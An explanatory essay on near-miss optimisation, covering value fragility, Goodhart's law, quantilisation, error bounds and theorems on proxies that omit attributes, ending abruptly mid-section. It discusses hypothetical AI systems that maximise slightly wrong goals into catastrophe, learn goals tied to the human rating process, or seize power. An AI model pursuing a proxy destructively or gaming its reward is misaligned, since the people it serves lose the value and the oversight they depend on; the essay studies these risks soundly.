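# Near-Miss Optimisation: When Slightly Wrong Goals, and Competition, Destroy Most of What Is Valued

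## What does it mean to optimise a value almost, but not quite, right?

Near-miss optimisation means pursuing a goal that is close to, but not exactly, what someone wants, or pursuing the right goal with slightly too little effort. People who study AI safety and ethics disagree about how much value such a miss destroys. Some expect a goal that is 95 per cent right to deliver roughly 95 per cent of the value, while others expect it to deliver close to nothing once a powerful enough optimiser pursues it. They also disagree about whether competition between organisms, firms or machines produces similar losses without anyone having chosen a faulty goal.

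Suppose a household wants a program to plan its meals for nutrition, taste, cost and variety, but the programmer leaves variety out of the score. If the program picks one of twenty weekly menus from a cookbook, the omission hardly matters, because the cookbook's author already varied the dishes. If the program can compose any sequence of meals, the highest-scoring plan repeats the dish with the best mix of nutrition, taste and cost 1,095 times a year. The programmer's mistake is the same in both cases, but in the second the program can choose from a much wider range of plans.

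### Value, proxy, pressure and loss

The *true value* is what the household wants, written as a function V that scores every possible outcome. V depends on several *attributes*, which here are nutrition, taste, cost and variety. The *proxy* is the measure U that the program maximises instead of V. The difference between U and V, here the missing attribute, is an *error in the target*.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process concentrates outcomes on those that score highest by its measure. Choosing the best of twenty menus applies far less pressure than choosing the best of all possible sequences. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses quantilisation, a method that deliberately limits this pressure and makes it easy to quantify. The method starts with a collection of options that people trust, such as menus written by human cooks, and chooses at random from the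 top fraction f, ranked by proxy score. If the proxy errs by at most c on average across the collection, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the overrating falls within that top fraction. With c at 0.1 points, the limit is 1 point for the top tenth, 10 points for the top hundredth and 100,000 points for the top millionth. The actual error may be far below this limit, but an error too small to notice on average can still dominate the few options that a strong optimiser chooses from. Demski and Garrabrant are wary of quantilisation as a remedy because it is unclear where a trusted collection should come from, and because reducing f will seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly quite suddenly.

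A *catastrophic loss* is the loss of more than half of the attainable true value. V is scaled so that an outcome with nothing of value in it scores zero. If maximising the proxy leads to outcome x and the best attainable outcome is x\*, the share of value kept is V(x)/V(x\*), and a catastrophic loss leaves this share below one half. This sense of the word is unusual because a loss can be catastrophic even when everyone ends up far better off than today. For example, if the best attainable future is worth a thousand times the present world and an optimiser delivers one worth a hundred times the present, 90 per cent of the attainable value is lost.

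The measure depends on where zero lies and how good the best attainable outcome is, and both judgements are contestable. A future only as good as the present would be a loss of half the attainable value to someone who thinks the best possible future is twice as good as the present, but a nearly total loss to someone who thinks it is a million times as good.

### Weak effort and wrong targets

"Almost right" can describe two different failures, an incomplete search for the right goal or the pursuit of a slightly wrong one. Suppose a second meal planner scores all four attributes correctly but stops after checking a few hundred plans. It returns a plan perhaps 95 per cent as good as the best one, and another hour of computing closes part of the gap. With the same extra hour, the planner that ignores variety finds a slightly cheaper, slightly tastier dish to repeat.

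We can therefore tell the two apart by adding effort. When the target is right, further search can reduce the loss but not increase it, provided the program keeps the best plan it has found. When the target is wrong, further search raises U, but V may rise or fall. The phrase "95 per cent right" obscures this difference because it can mean either that the outcome achieves 95 per cent of the attainable V, which makes the loss 5 per cent by definition, or that the proxy contains 95 per cent of the right attributes, which doesn't by itself determine the size of the loss.

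Putting in 5 per cent less effort can also lose the whole result, as a bridge with 95 per cent of its span in place carries no traffic. Weak effort can also interact with a wrong score. If a planner's score is bad, the household may do better when the planner searches less thoroughly, because it then stays among ordinary menus, where the score works tolerably well.

### The claim that value is fragile

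The best-known pessimist about errors in the target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He would welcome a civilisation of beings who look nothing like humans and pursue pleasures no human could follow. But he argues that human values favour such a civilisation, while most other goals would lead to a dull future.

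Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all human values but did not dislike repetition would find one excellent experience and replay it forever. He also describes a mind that values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether the discovery or the friend is real. A third mind makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky concedes that he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

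Optimising a value almost right is often compared to dialling a telephone number with one of its ten digits wrong, which does not reach someone who is nine-tenths the right person. The comparison suits Yudkowsky's cases, in which the other attributes are not worth much without the missing one. But it goes further than he does, because every digit of a telephone number is critical, whereas he writes that only some losses, though more than one, would destroy everything. A letter with a misspelt street usually arrives, because the town, postcode and name carry much of the same information. Much of the disagreement about near misses is about whether human value is more like a telephone number or a postal address.

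Yudkowsky argues that even if boredom evolved because it is useful, a successful mind need not have it, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An efficient optimiser explores until exploring stops helping, then repeats the best option it has found. On his account, the human wish for constant novelty for its own sake is one particular product of evolution. This seems right, but the essay does not prove the general claim. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his earlier posts and that he is just delivering the conclusion.

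In MIRI's 2013 post *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, he also describes a possible way round the problem, "indirect normativity". An AI's makers would direct it towards what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and understood their own decision processes, instead of giving it a list of good ideas. If two projects both did this correctly, the results might be of about equal value even if one project's researchers were 20 per cent nicer and kinder. So the fragility he has in mind applies to goals that someone writes down directly.

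### The general version, and its trouble with people

In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith draws a broader lesson from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead to places without value. The claim for any two agents is that a future one has optimised very hard will be poor by the other's standards, even if their values differ only slightly. Carlsmith credits the writer Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special cases of "slightly different", and each one does delete a whole attribute. But Yudkowsky has also made the general claim, writing elsewhere that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI built to follow the mutated version would fall off rapidly.

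In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, the true value and a slightly wrong version of it are correlated within a small set of options. Extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger set, where the correlation breaks down, so a maximal score on the wrong version is no evidence about the true value. One should then expect about as much true value as a randomly chosen outcome contains, and most people would value a random arrangement of matter at roughly nothing. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive. Its weak step is the breakdown of the correlation, since a defender still has to explain when and why it happens.

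If the argument holds, it also applies to people. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger going from Balboa Park to West Oakland can take any train, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but the futures they would build if they took their principles to the limit have almost nothing in common.

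Carlsmith describes two extreme implications of this idea, neither of which he accepts. Two utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe close to worthless, and a person whose values shift a little after reading a book would have reason to fear handing the future to their later self. He thinks that a great many humans would create a far better future than an AI that maximised paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal. He offers no proof of this judgement, but it counts against any version of the claim in which arbitrarily small differences in values can be ruinous.

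Such a limit would need numbers, or at least a clear statement of whether the dangerous amount of optimisation depends on the size of the error. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post about errors bad enough to cause human extinction, separates two readings. On the first, every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation, which may differ from goal to goal. On the second, a single amount is dangerous for every wrong goal. The first is much less worrying, because the dangerous amount might grow without limit as the error shrinks, and a sufficiently careful designer could then stay safe at any given level of power. On the second, shrinking the error would not make that single amount of optimisation safe unless the designer removed the error entirely.

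### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

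- Regressional: the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets players who are less good than their height suggested.
- Extremal: pressure pushes outcomes beyond the range in which the proxy and the true value went together. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, and there its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way.
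- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. Carrying an umbrella goes with rain, but it will not bring rain.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These differ a lot in severity. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the noise follows a normal distribution, a higher score still means a higher true value on average. The outcome is worse than the score suggests, but not bad. Sometimes a chooser can even correct the error. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a quantity with a variance of 1, and a measurement that adds or subtracts 10 with even odds. Anyone who knows this can tell from nearly every reading whether to add or subtract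 10 to recover the true value. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law. The objection has some force under the definition above, since a noisy proxy of this kind still tracks its target.

Extremal error matters most for a single powerful optimiser. The meal planner makes this error because its score works well on cookbook menus but fails on plans that no cook would write. The error can also appear without warning, because a proxy may look sound at every level of optimisation that anyone has tried. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A designer who has dealt with noise has therefore learned little about the later variants. Formal theorems about proxies that omit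 or misweigh an attribute give more exact conditions under which the damage is large.

### What competition adds

In the cases so far, somebody writes a score and a machine maximises it. Competition can have a similar effect without either. *Selection* is change in a population that happens because some variants survive or leave copies more often than others. A *lineage* is a line of descent whose members inherit traits, such as organisms, the routines that firms hand down, or AI models and the prompts that people copy from one system to the next. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure, in which the survivors of one generation determine what is likely in the next. This can concentrate a population on whatever spreads best, even if no participant has a goal.

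Suppose ten companies sell meal-planning apps. Every month the one with the fewest subscribers closes, and a newcomer copies the leader's code with small changes. After a few years the surviving code is very good at gaining subscribers, even if nobody set out to maximise subscriptions. Competition has optimised the code, but perhaps for the wrong goal, since gaining subscribers is not the same as planning good meals.

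How bad that error is depends on the customers. If they cancel when the food becomes monotonous, competition restores the variety a programmer forgot, more reliably than the programmer would have. But if they sign a yearly contract after one free week, the code that produces the best first week wins, and a company that spends money improving the third month falls behind. On the largest scale, lineages that care about anything besides their own spread might lose out in the same way over very long periods.

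A faulty contest is also harder to repair than a faulty score. The programmer who left variety out of the score can add a line of code, but a company that sees the free-trial week making its menus worse cannot fix the problem alone, because it would lose customers to its rivals.

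## When does a small error cost only a little?

Suppose the programmer adds variety to the meal planner's score. The new score is still imperfect, but it is within 2 points out of 100 of the true value of every plan the program could compose. If the program searches all of those plans and picks the one with the highest score, that plan's true value is at most 4 points below the best plan's, no matter how powerful the program is. This result can be proved in three lines, and it is the strongest argument that near misses are usually harmless.

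### Closeness everywhere

Write ε for the largest gap between the proxy U and the true value V at any outcome the optimiser can choose. Let x\* be the outcome with the highest V, and x the outcome with the highest U, which the optimiser picks. Then:

- V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε, because U overrates x by at most ε.
- U(x) ≥ U(x\*), because x has the highest proxy score.
- U(x\*) ≥ V(x\*) − ε, because U underrates x\* by at most ε.

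Together these give V(x) ≥ V(x\*) − 2ε. In the worst case with ε = 2, for example, the best plan is worth 100 but scores 98, a plan worth 96 also scores 98, and the program picks the second.

This result does not depend on the number of options or how thoroughly the optimiser searches them. Because ε caps the error at every outcome, a stronger optimiser has no large error to find. With quantilisation, the error was small only on average, so harder selection could pick an option where the error was large. A program that stops early, with a proxy score δ below the maximum, loses at most 2ε + δ. The δ term matters in machine learning, where Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that under realistic conditions training does not produce models that satisfy their stated objective.

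Because the loss is at most 2ε, a catastrophic loss of more than half of V(x\*), the best attainable value, requires the proxy to misjudge at least one reachable outcome by more than a quarter of V(x\*). If ε is 5 per cent of V(x\*), at least 90 per cent of that value survives. Doubling every proxy score can change ε without changing any choice, so one should measure ε after rescaling the proxy to fit V as closely as possible.

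*The Plan − 2023 Version*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, uses this bound to argue that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". In his example, planners judge a Soviet nail factory by the number of nails it makes, so it makes huge numbers of thumbtacks that are useless as nails. When they switch to weight, it makes big useless chunks of metal. Counting nails works tolerably while the factory makes ordinary nails, but stops working once the factory can score well by making something else. *Value generalisation theory of change* similarly argues that AI safety methods, which are typically designed with one imagined scenario in mind, fail where the proxy stops being a reasonable approximation.

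In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training AI on human judgements, one participant disputes the slogan. The participant recalls deciding at the age of 20 to maximise the number of pages read per day, and predictably read light, quick books that gave very little of what they wanted from reading. Light books, the participant objects, are hardly an exotic domain to which the measure failed to generalise. This is a fair complaint about the word "generalisation", which suggests that trouble starts only in unfamiliar situations. But it does not affect the bound, because page counts were always a bad approximation of what the reader got from light books. They had seemed adequate only because the reader had not been choosing books by length and speed.

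The bound is also stricter than necessary. According to the same dialogue, a proxy can sometimes be more wrong about outcomes that both it and the true value rank very low. A plan worth 10 points could score 60 without changing which plan is chosen, provided that a good plan scores 98. A proxy can even be far off and still lead to the best outcome. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case with two attributes, x and y, where the true value is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, spending everything on x gives a true value of 5, half the maximum, and a proxy score of zero. But the proxy and the true value are both highest when the whole budget goes to y, so maximising the proxy loses nothing.

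### Flat tops

The 2ε bound holds whatever the shape of V. When V is smooth, the loss is often much smaller. Let a be the amount of salt in the household's food, measured so that the best amount is 1, and let

V(a) = 1 − (a − 1)².

A planner that uses 5 per cent too much salt achieves V(1.05) = 0.9975, a loss of 0.25 per cent. A 10 per cent error loses 1 per cent of the value, and a 20 per cent error loses 4 per cent. Only an error of more than about 71 per cent loses over half the value.

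The reason is that a smooth curve is level at its top. For a small error e around the best amount a\*,

V(a\* + e) ≈ V(a\*) + V′(a\*)e + ½V″(a\*)e².

The slope V′(a\*) is zero at the maximum, so the term in e vanishes and the loss grows with e². Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Economists call a loss proportional to e *first-order* and a loss proportional to e² *second-order*.

The same example shows that the 2ε bound can be much larger than the actual loss. If the programmer thinks the best amount of salt is 1.05, the proxy is U(a) = 1 − (a − 1.05)². For amounts between 0 and 2, U differs from V by at most 0.1025, so the bound on the loss is 20.5 per cent. The actual loss is 0.25 per cent.

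*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research outline, says that small changes usually have small effects. If values behave like a convex loss function, roughly a smooth bowl, a small change in its parameters moves the optimum only slightly. But the outline also says that adding a minus sign to a description of human values changes one bit and produces the worst possible result. So a "small" error has to mean a small difference in how the intended and mistaken functions score outcomes. A one-byte difference in a 1,000-byte specification, as in Yudkowsky's example, might be small or enormous by this measure.

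A flat top gives little protection if it is very narrow. With V(a) = 1 − 200(a − 1)², a 5 per cent error loses half the value. If the best outcome lies at the edge of what is possible, the curve may still be rising there. In Neth's example, moving 5 per cent of the budget from y to x reduces the value by 2.5 per cent and moving 10 per cent reduces it by 5 per cent, so the loss is first-order. A function with a cliff, as with the unfinished bridge, gives no protection to someone who stops just short.

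### Small errors by many agents

An agent that makes a small mistake near the peak of its own payoff curve loses very little, but other people can lose much more from the same mistake. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed this in 1985, in work including *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* They call behaviour *near-rational* if it falls short of the best choice but the person or firm loses only a second-order amount as a result.

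Akerlof and Yellen mainly apply this idea to recessions and booms. Suppose the money supply rises by 5 per cent. If every firm raised its prices and wages by 5 per cent, output and employment would stay the same. But suppose some firms follow a rule of thumb and leave theirs unchanged. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, each firm has some power over its own price. A price that is slightly too low brings in extra sales that almost make up for the thinner margin, so the firm's profit barely changes near its peak. Firms also pay efficiency wages, which are above the market rate because better-paid workers are more productive. A slightly wrong wage also barely changes profit, and unemployed workers are ready to take new jobs.

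The firms that do nothing therefore lose only a second-order amount of profit. But average prices rise by less than the money supply, so people can afford to buy more, and output and employment rise in proportion to the original shock. If the money supply shrinks instead, the same rule of thumb puts people out of work. The firms' losses are small only because they have market power. A perfectly competitive firm that charged slightly more than its rivals would lose all its customers. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* finds a similar effect in a competitive setting, where some fraction of firms hire and produce more when demand rises.

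A toy calculation shows where the extra loss comes from. Suppose firm i chooses an output aᵢ and earns

1 − (aᵢ − 1)² + (A − 1),

where A is the average output of all firms. A single firm in a large economy has no noticeable effect on A, so its best choice is aᵢ = 1. If one firm produces 5 per cent too little, it loses 0.25 per cent. If every firm does so, each loses 0.25 per cent through its own error and another 5 per cent because A has fallen. Yet no firm can recover more than the 0.25 per cent by correcting itself, so none has much reason to bother.

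Two features of the example produce the large loss. First, the firms all err in the same direction, as they would if they used the same rule of thumb. If half the firms produced 5 per cent too much and half 5 per cent too little, A would stay at 1 and the loss would be 0.25 per cent. Second, the economy does not start at the output that maximises joint earnings. Every firm would earn 1.25 if they all produced 1.5, although no firm would choose that alone. From there, a joint cut of 0.05 would lower each firm's earnings by only 0.0025, because joint earnings change very little near their maximum.

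The careful firms can make the effect larger. If half the firms leave their prices alone after the 5 per cent rise in the money supply, and the other half raise theirs by the full 5 per cent, the average price rises by 2.5 per cent. But firms often want to stay in line with their competitors. If a careful firm's best price depends 80 per cent on the average price and 20 per cent on the money supply, the careful firms raise their prices by only about 1.7 per cent, and the average rises by about 0.8 per cent. The inert firms are then about 1.7 per cent away from their own best price, so on a quadratic curve their mistake costs them a ninth of what a 5 per cent error would. The economy ends up further from where it would have been if every firm had adjusted, and each inert firm has even less reason to notice its mistake. If careful firms did better by moving against the average, they would offset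 part of the others' inertia.

Near misses by many agents can therefore do a lot of harm even when each agent loses very little by its own standard. Measuring those individual losses would not reveal the harm.

### Learned faces and learned values

The 2ε bound assumes a proxy that is already close to the true value. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), suggests that machine learning might provide such a proxy. In the usual examples of fragile value, a person writes down what matters and forgets something, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern learned model's impression of a face is imperfect in a different way, and most of the time it would meet her standard for "very facelike". An AI that learned human values in this way might be somewhat wrong and still create what people would recognise as a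 "wondrous utopia", though not the best one.

Grace also questions whether an AI's first set of values would be final. If AI systems become a large part of the world without abruptly taking it over, people can keep modifying them. The outcome then depends on how strong the effect of the errors is compared with people's ability to correct them, which she treats as an empirical question.

The main reply to the face argument is that typical samples differ from optimised extremes. A model that generates faces draws images much like its training photographs, rather than searching all possible images for the most facelike one. When people run a plain search for the image that most strongly activates part of a trained vision network, they tend to get noise and unrecognisable high-frequency patterns. So good samples show that a model is accurate where it samples, whereas the 2ε bound requires accuracy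 wherever an optimiser might go. The reply seems correct, but it matters only for systems that maximise, because a system that imitates or samples stays mostly within the region where the evidence from faces applies.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* extends Grace's argument. One participant imagines giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of happiness, including picnics and camping trips, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. That many examples might settle every aspect that matters and leave only harmless ones open. The participant would not mind if the AI preferred happy people running as software, but would be horrified if it preferred people who act as if they are having fun but experience nothing. The other participant agrees that an AI would probably learn a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, and thinks things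 might turn out all right if someone managed to make that concept the AI's goal, but worries that training on human ratings would instead give the AI a goal based on the rating process, in which case having an accurate picture of V would not help.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI optimises long-term goals extremely hard. But he does not think people should build such AIs, and prefers systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Pictures designed to fool image classifiers can cause mistakes no human would make, yet the classifiers are reliable enough for practical use, even on some images unlike their training data. Similarly, an AI's refusals need to work on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, a much smaller set than all conceivable inputs. Carlsmith still calls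 it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives, and his analogy does not show that their refusals would be reliable.

### What the harmless case needs

The 2ε guarantee holds only if the proxy is close to the true value at every outcome the optimiser can reach. Those outcomes depend on the optimiser's abilities as well as on the proxy, so the same proxy may be safe for one program and unsafe for a stronger one. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith considers an AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. He finds it unclear how much optimisation would make it behave radically differently from an AI with the right ideas, and nobody has a general way to calculate the amount.

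Ordinary testing is poor evidence that a score is close to the true goal everywhere, because rare but very large errors are the hardest to rule out. Suppose a meal planner can reach a million plans, and its score is badly wrong about one terrible plan, which it ranks first. A random check of 1,000 plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of including that plan, but a program that searches all million will certainly choose it. Testers could do better by running an optimiser on the score and inspecting the plans it finds, although they would still miss errors in plans their optimiser can't reach.

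Given closeness, the 2ε bound holds even if V is jagged or a tiny change in the score makes the program jump from one cuisine to another. Smoothness can make the loss far smaller than 2ε when the program ends up near the best outcome, where V is nearly flat. Without closeness, smoothness guarantees very little, because a score that omits an attribute altogether can lead the program far from that flat region.

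## What happens when one thing that matters is left out or weighted wrongly?

A household has a budget of 1 to divide between food, x, and heating, y. The true value of a split is V = √(xy). This is highest, at 0.5, when the household spends half on each, and zero when it spends nothing on one of them. A program will choose the split by maximising a proxy that the programmer has to give it.

The proxy x^0.6 · y^0.4 has the right shape but the wrong weights. It is highest when 0.6 of the budget goes on food and 0.4 on heating, which gives a true value of 0.490, a loss of 2 per cent. The proxy 0.51x + 0.49y has weights much closer to equal, but moving a penny from heating to food always raises the score, however cold the house is. The program therefore spends everything on food, and the true value is 0. A proxy that omits heating, U = x, gives the same result.

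Now suppose x and y are amounts of rice from two equally good shops, so V = x + y. Every way of spending the budget is worth 1, so optimising any of the three proxies loses no value.

| Proxy | Split with the highest score (x, y) | Value if V = √(xy) | Value if V = x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.6 · y^0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.490 | 1 |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss depends on whether the attributes can replace one another, and on whether maximising the proxy leads to a corner, where one of them gets nothing. A corner does no harm when the attributes are rice from two shops, but it is ruinous when they are food and heating, because neither can replace the other. Maximising a proxy with diminishing returns to both attributes avoids the corner. The household would lose half the attainable value only if the exponents in the first proxy were as lopsided as 0.93 and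 0.07. With the straight-line proxy, weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999 are enough to lose all of it.

The straight-line proxy looks like a near miss only because its weights are nearly equal. As the split varies, its score stays between 0.49 and 0.51, while V rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0. However the proxy is rescaled, its largest gap from V is at least 0.25. That is half of V's maximum, so the 2ε bound allows a total loss.

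With more attributes, the loss from omitting one varies just as widely, depending on how V combines them. Suppose ten attributes share a budget and V is the sum of their square roots, so that each has diminishing returns but none is essential. If the proxy omits one and the program spreads the budget evenly over the other nine, V falls by about 5 per cent. If V is instead the product of the ten attributes, the same omission reduces it to zero, because the omitted attribute gets none of the budget.

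### Attributes that draw on the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) generalises the case in which a proxy omits something. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and V rises with each of them. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. A person can describe only some of the attributes to a robot, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy built from those attributes is as high as possible.

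By their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy score. It could then spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", as the rice example shows. The theorem establishes where the omitted attributes end up, but the harm depends on how much V falls as a result.

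One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity and especially well-being are harder to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, V rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

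The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute and is worth 20. If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the final state has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and is worth 14.1. The system keeps 71 per cent of the attainable value even though its goal omits half the attributes. Because V is a sum, extra revenue partly makes up for the lost well-being.

### How far an omitted attribute can fall

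Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of value, however low, optimising a fixed proxy that omits an attribute drives V down to that level or below if two conditions hold. First, ignoring the floors, the states that are within the resource limit and worth at least that much must form a *compact* set, which loosely means that pushing the world ever further in any one direction eventually exceeds the resource limit or brings value below that level. Second, the omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.

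Diminishing returns are enough for compactness if V and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and no attribute becomes almost free. Diminishing returns here means that an attribute's *sensitivity*, the gain in V from spending slightly more on it, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

For example, let x be income and y be health, both measured from today's level, and suppose a person can gain one unit of income only by giving up one unit of health. Let

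V = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y),

which is zero today and cannot be higher under this constraint. A program that maximises income pushes health to its floor. If the floor is 1 unit below today's level, V falls to about −1.1. If it is 3 units below, V falls to −18, and if it is 5 units below, to −146. Each extra unit of income is worth less than the one before, while each further unit of lost health costs more.

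Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't show that harm will occur, since a floor may stop the decline early. In his example, x is happiness, y is beauty, V is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases.

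Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every V that has a lowest possible value. For example, Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes all values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, so maximising happiness leads to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds. In the food and heating example, V also has a lowest value, zero, and the household still loses all of it.

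Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it cannot lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. A university department that maximises its number of publications probably satisfies Actual Balance, because no number of papers would make up for their having no significance.

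These conditions are easier to apply to a real case than compactness. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because once the first theorem shows that the attribute will fall to its minimum, it adds only that this is worse than today. Neither condition determines how large the loss is or how soon it happens. Neth measures the size separately, against either the best state or the starting state. For someone who begins at (2, 2) and maximises happiness, the result is 2.4 units below the best state and 0.25 above where they started.

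### Changing the proxy in time

An incomplete proxy can be useful for a while. Suppose the household begins by spending 0.2 of its budget on food and 0.8 on heating, so that V is 0.4, and the program maximises food. V rises to 0.5 when food reaches half the budget, falls back to 0.4 when food reaches 0.8, and is still 0.22 at 0.95. Moving the last 0.05 from heating to food destroys that remaining 0.22, which is 44 per cent of the attainable value. If someone stops the program or changes its proxy when food reaches half the budget, the household loses nothing.

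Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways of preventing the decline. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy matches V while those attributes are constant, it then rises only when V does. But the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. The restriction can also leave little room to increase V. If the household has already spent its whole budget, a program that may not change heating cannot buy more food.

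The other remedy is to let a person update the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for those in the proxy. The person names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the robot improves them a little, and the person revises the list. V rises at each step as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts. This is no longer guaranteed once the attributes in the proxy are no more sensitive than the next most sensitive attribute.

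Combining the two methods gives a stronger result. If each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best attainable state. In effect, the robot keeps moving resources from where they matter least to where they matter most, until no further move would improve the outcome.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they care about, yet this procedure requires them to measure every attribute at some point, along with its effect on V. He suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether V is rising or falling, though that too may be hard to judge if the harm is delayed or if something else, such as a natural disaster, is lowering V at the same time. If the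 optimiser is an AI, it also has to let people switch it off. Neth's rule seems more realistic than the full procedure, but it is not guaranteed to reach the best state.

### One bad state among many

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes, which Neth calls *subset proxies*. He points out that a proxy can also include every attribute but in too simple a form, for example by adding x and y when V gives them different weights, or it can track something that has only correlated with the true value in the past. The first theorem covers proxies based on past correlation, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it contains, but it does not cover proxies with the wrong weights.

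Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a wider range of errors. They suppose that training guarantees some degree of similarity between V and the AI's value function U, and ask whether a U that similar to V can still be ruinous.

Their definition of an *optimiser* does not depend on how the AI works. An optimiser starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world, a target U and an amount of power k, and it returns new probabilities. It has to satisfy these conditions:

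- With k = 0, the probabilities stay as they were.
- As k increases, the expected value of U never falls.
- As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where U is close to its highest possible level, and the expected value of U approaches that level.

The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies the starting probability of each state s by e^(kU(s)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Another optimiser puts all the probability on a top-scoring state whenever k exceeds zero.

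Cross and colleagues call U *catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, the expected value of V falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit. They call U *η-catastrophic* if the expected value of V ends up no higher than η. Full catastrophe is much worse than losing more than half of the attainable value, and requiring it for every optimiser makes the definition stricter still. If a disaster and the best state tie for the highest score, U is not catastrophic in this sense, because some optimisers would choose the best state.

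The simplest version has a finite number of states, with values between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that U and V disagree on at most a fraction β of the states, but it does not limit the size of a disagreement. If no state has a V of 1 and β allows even one disagreement, U can equal V everywhere except at the worst state, where U is 1. Maximising that U selects the worst state.

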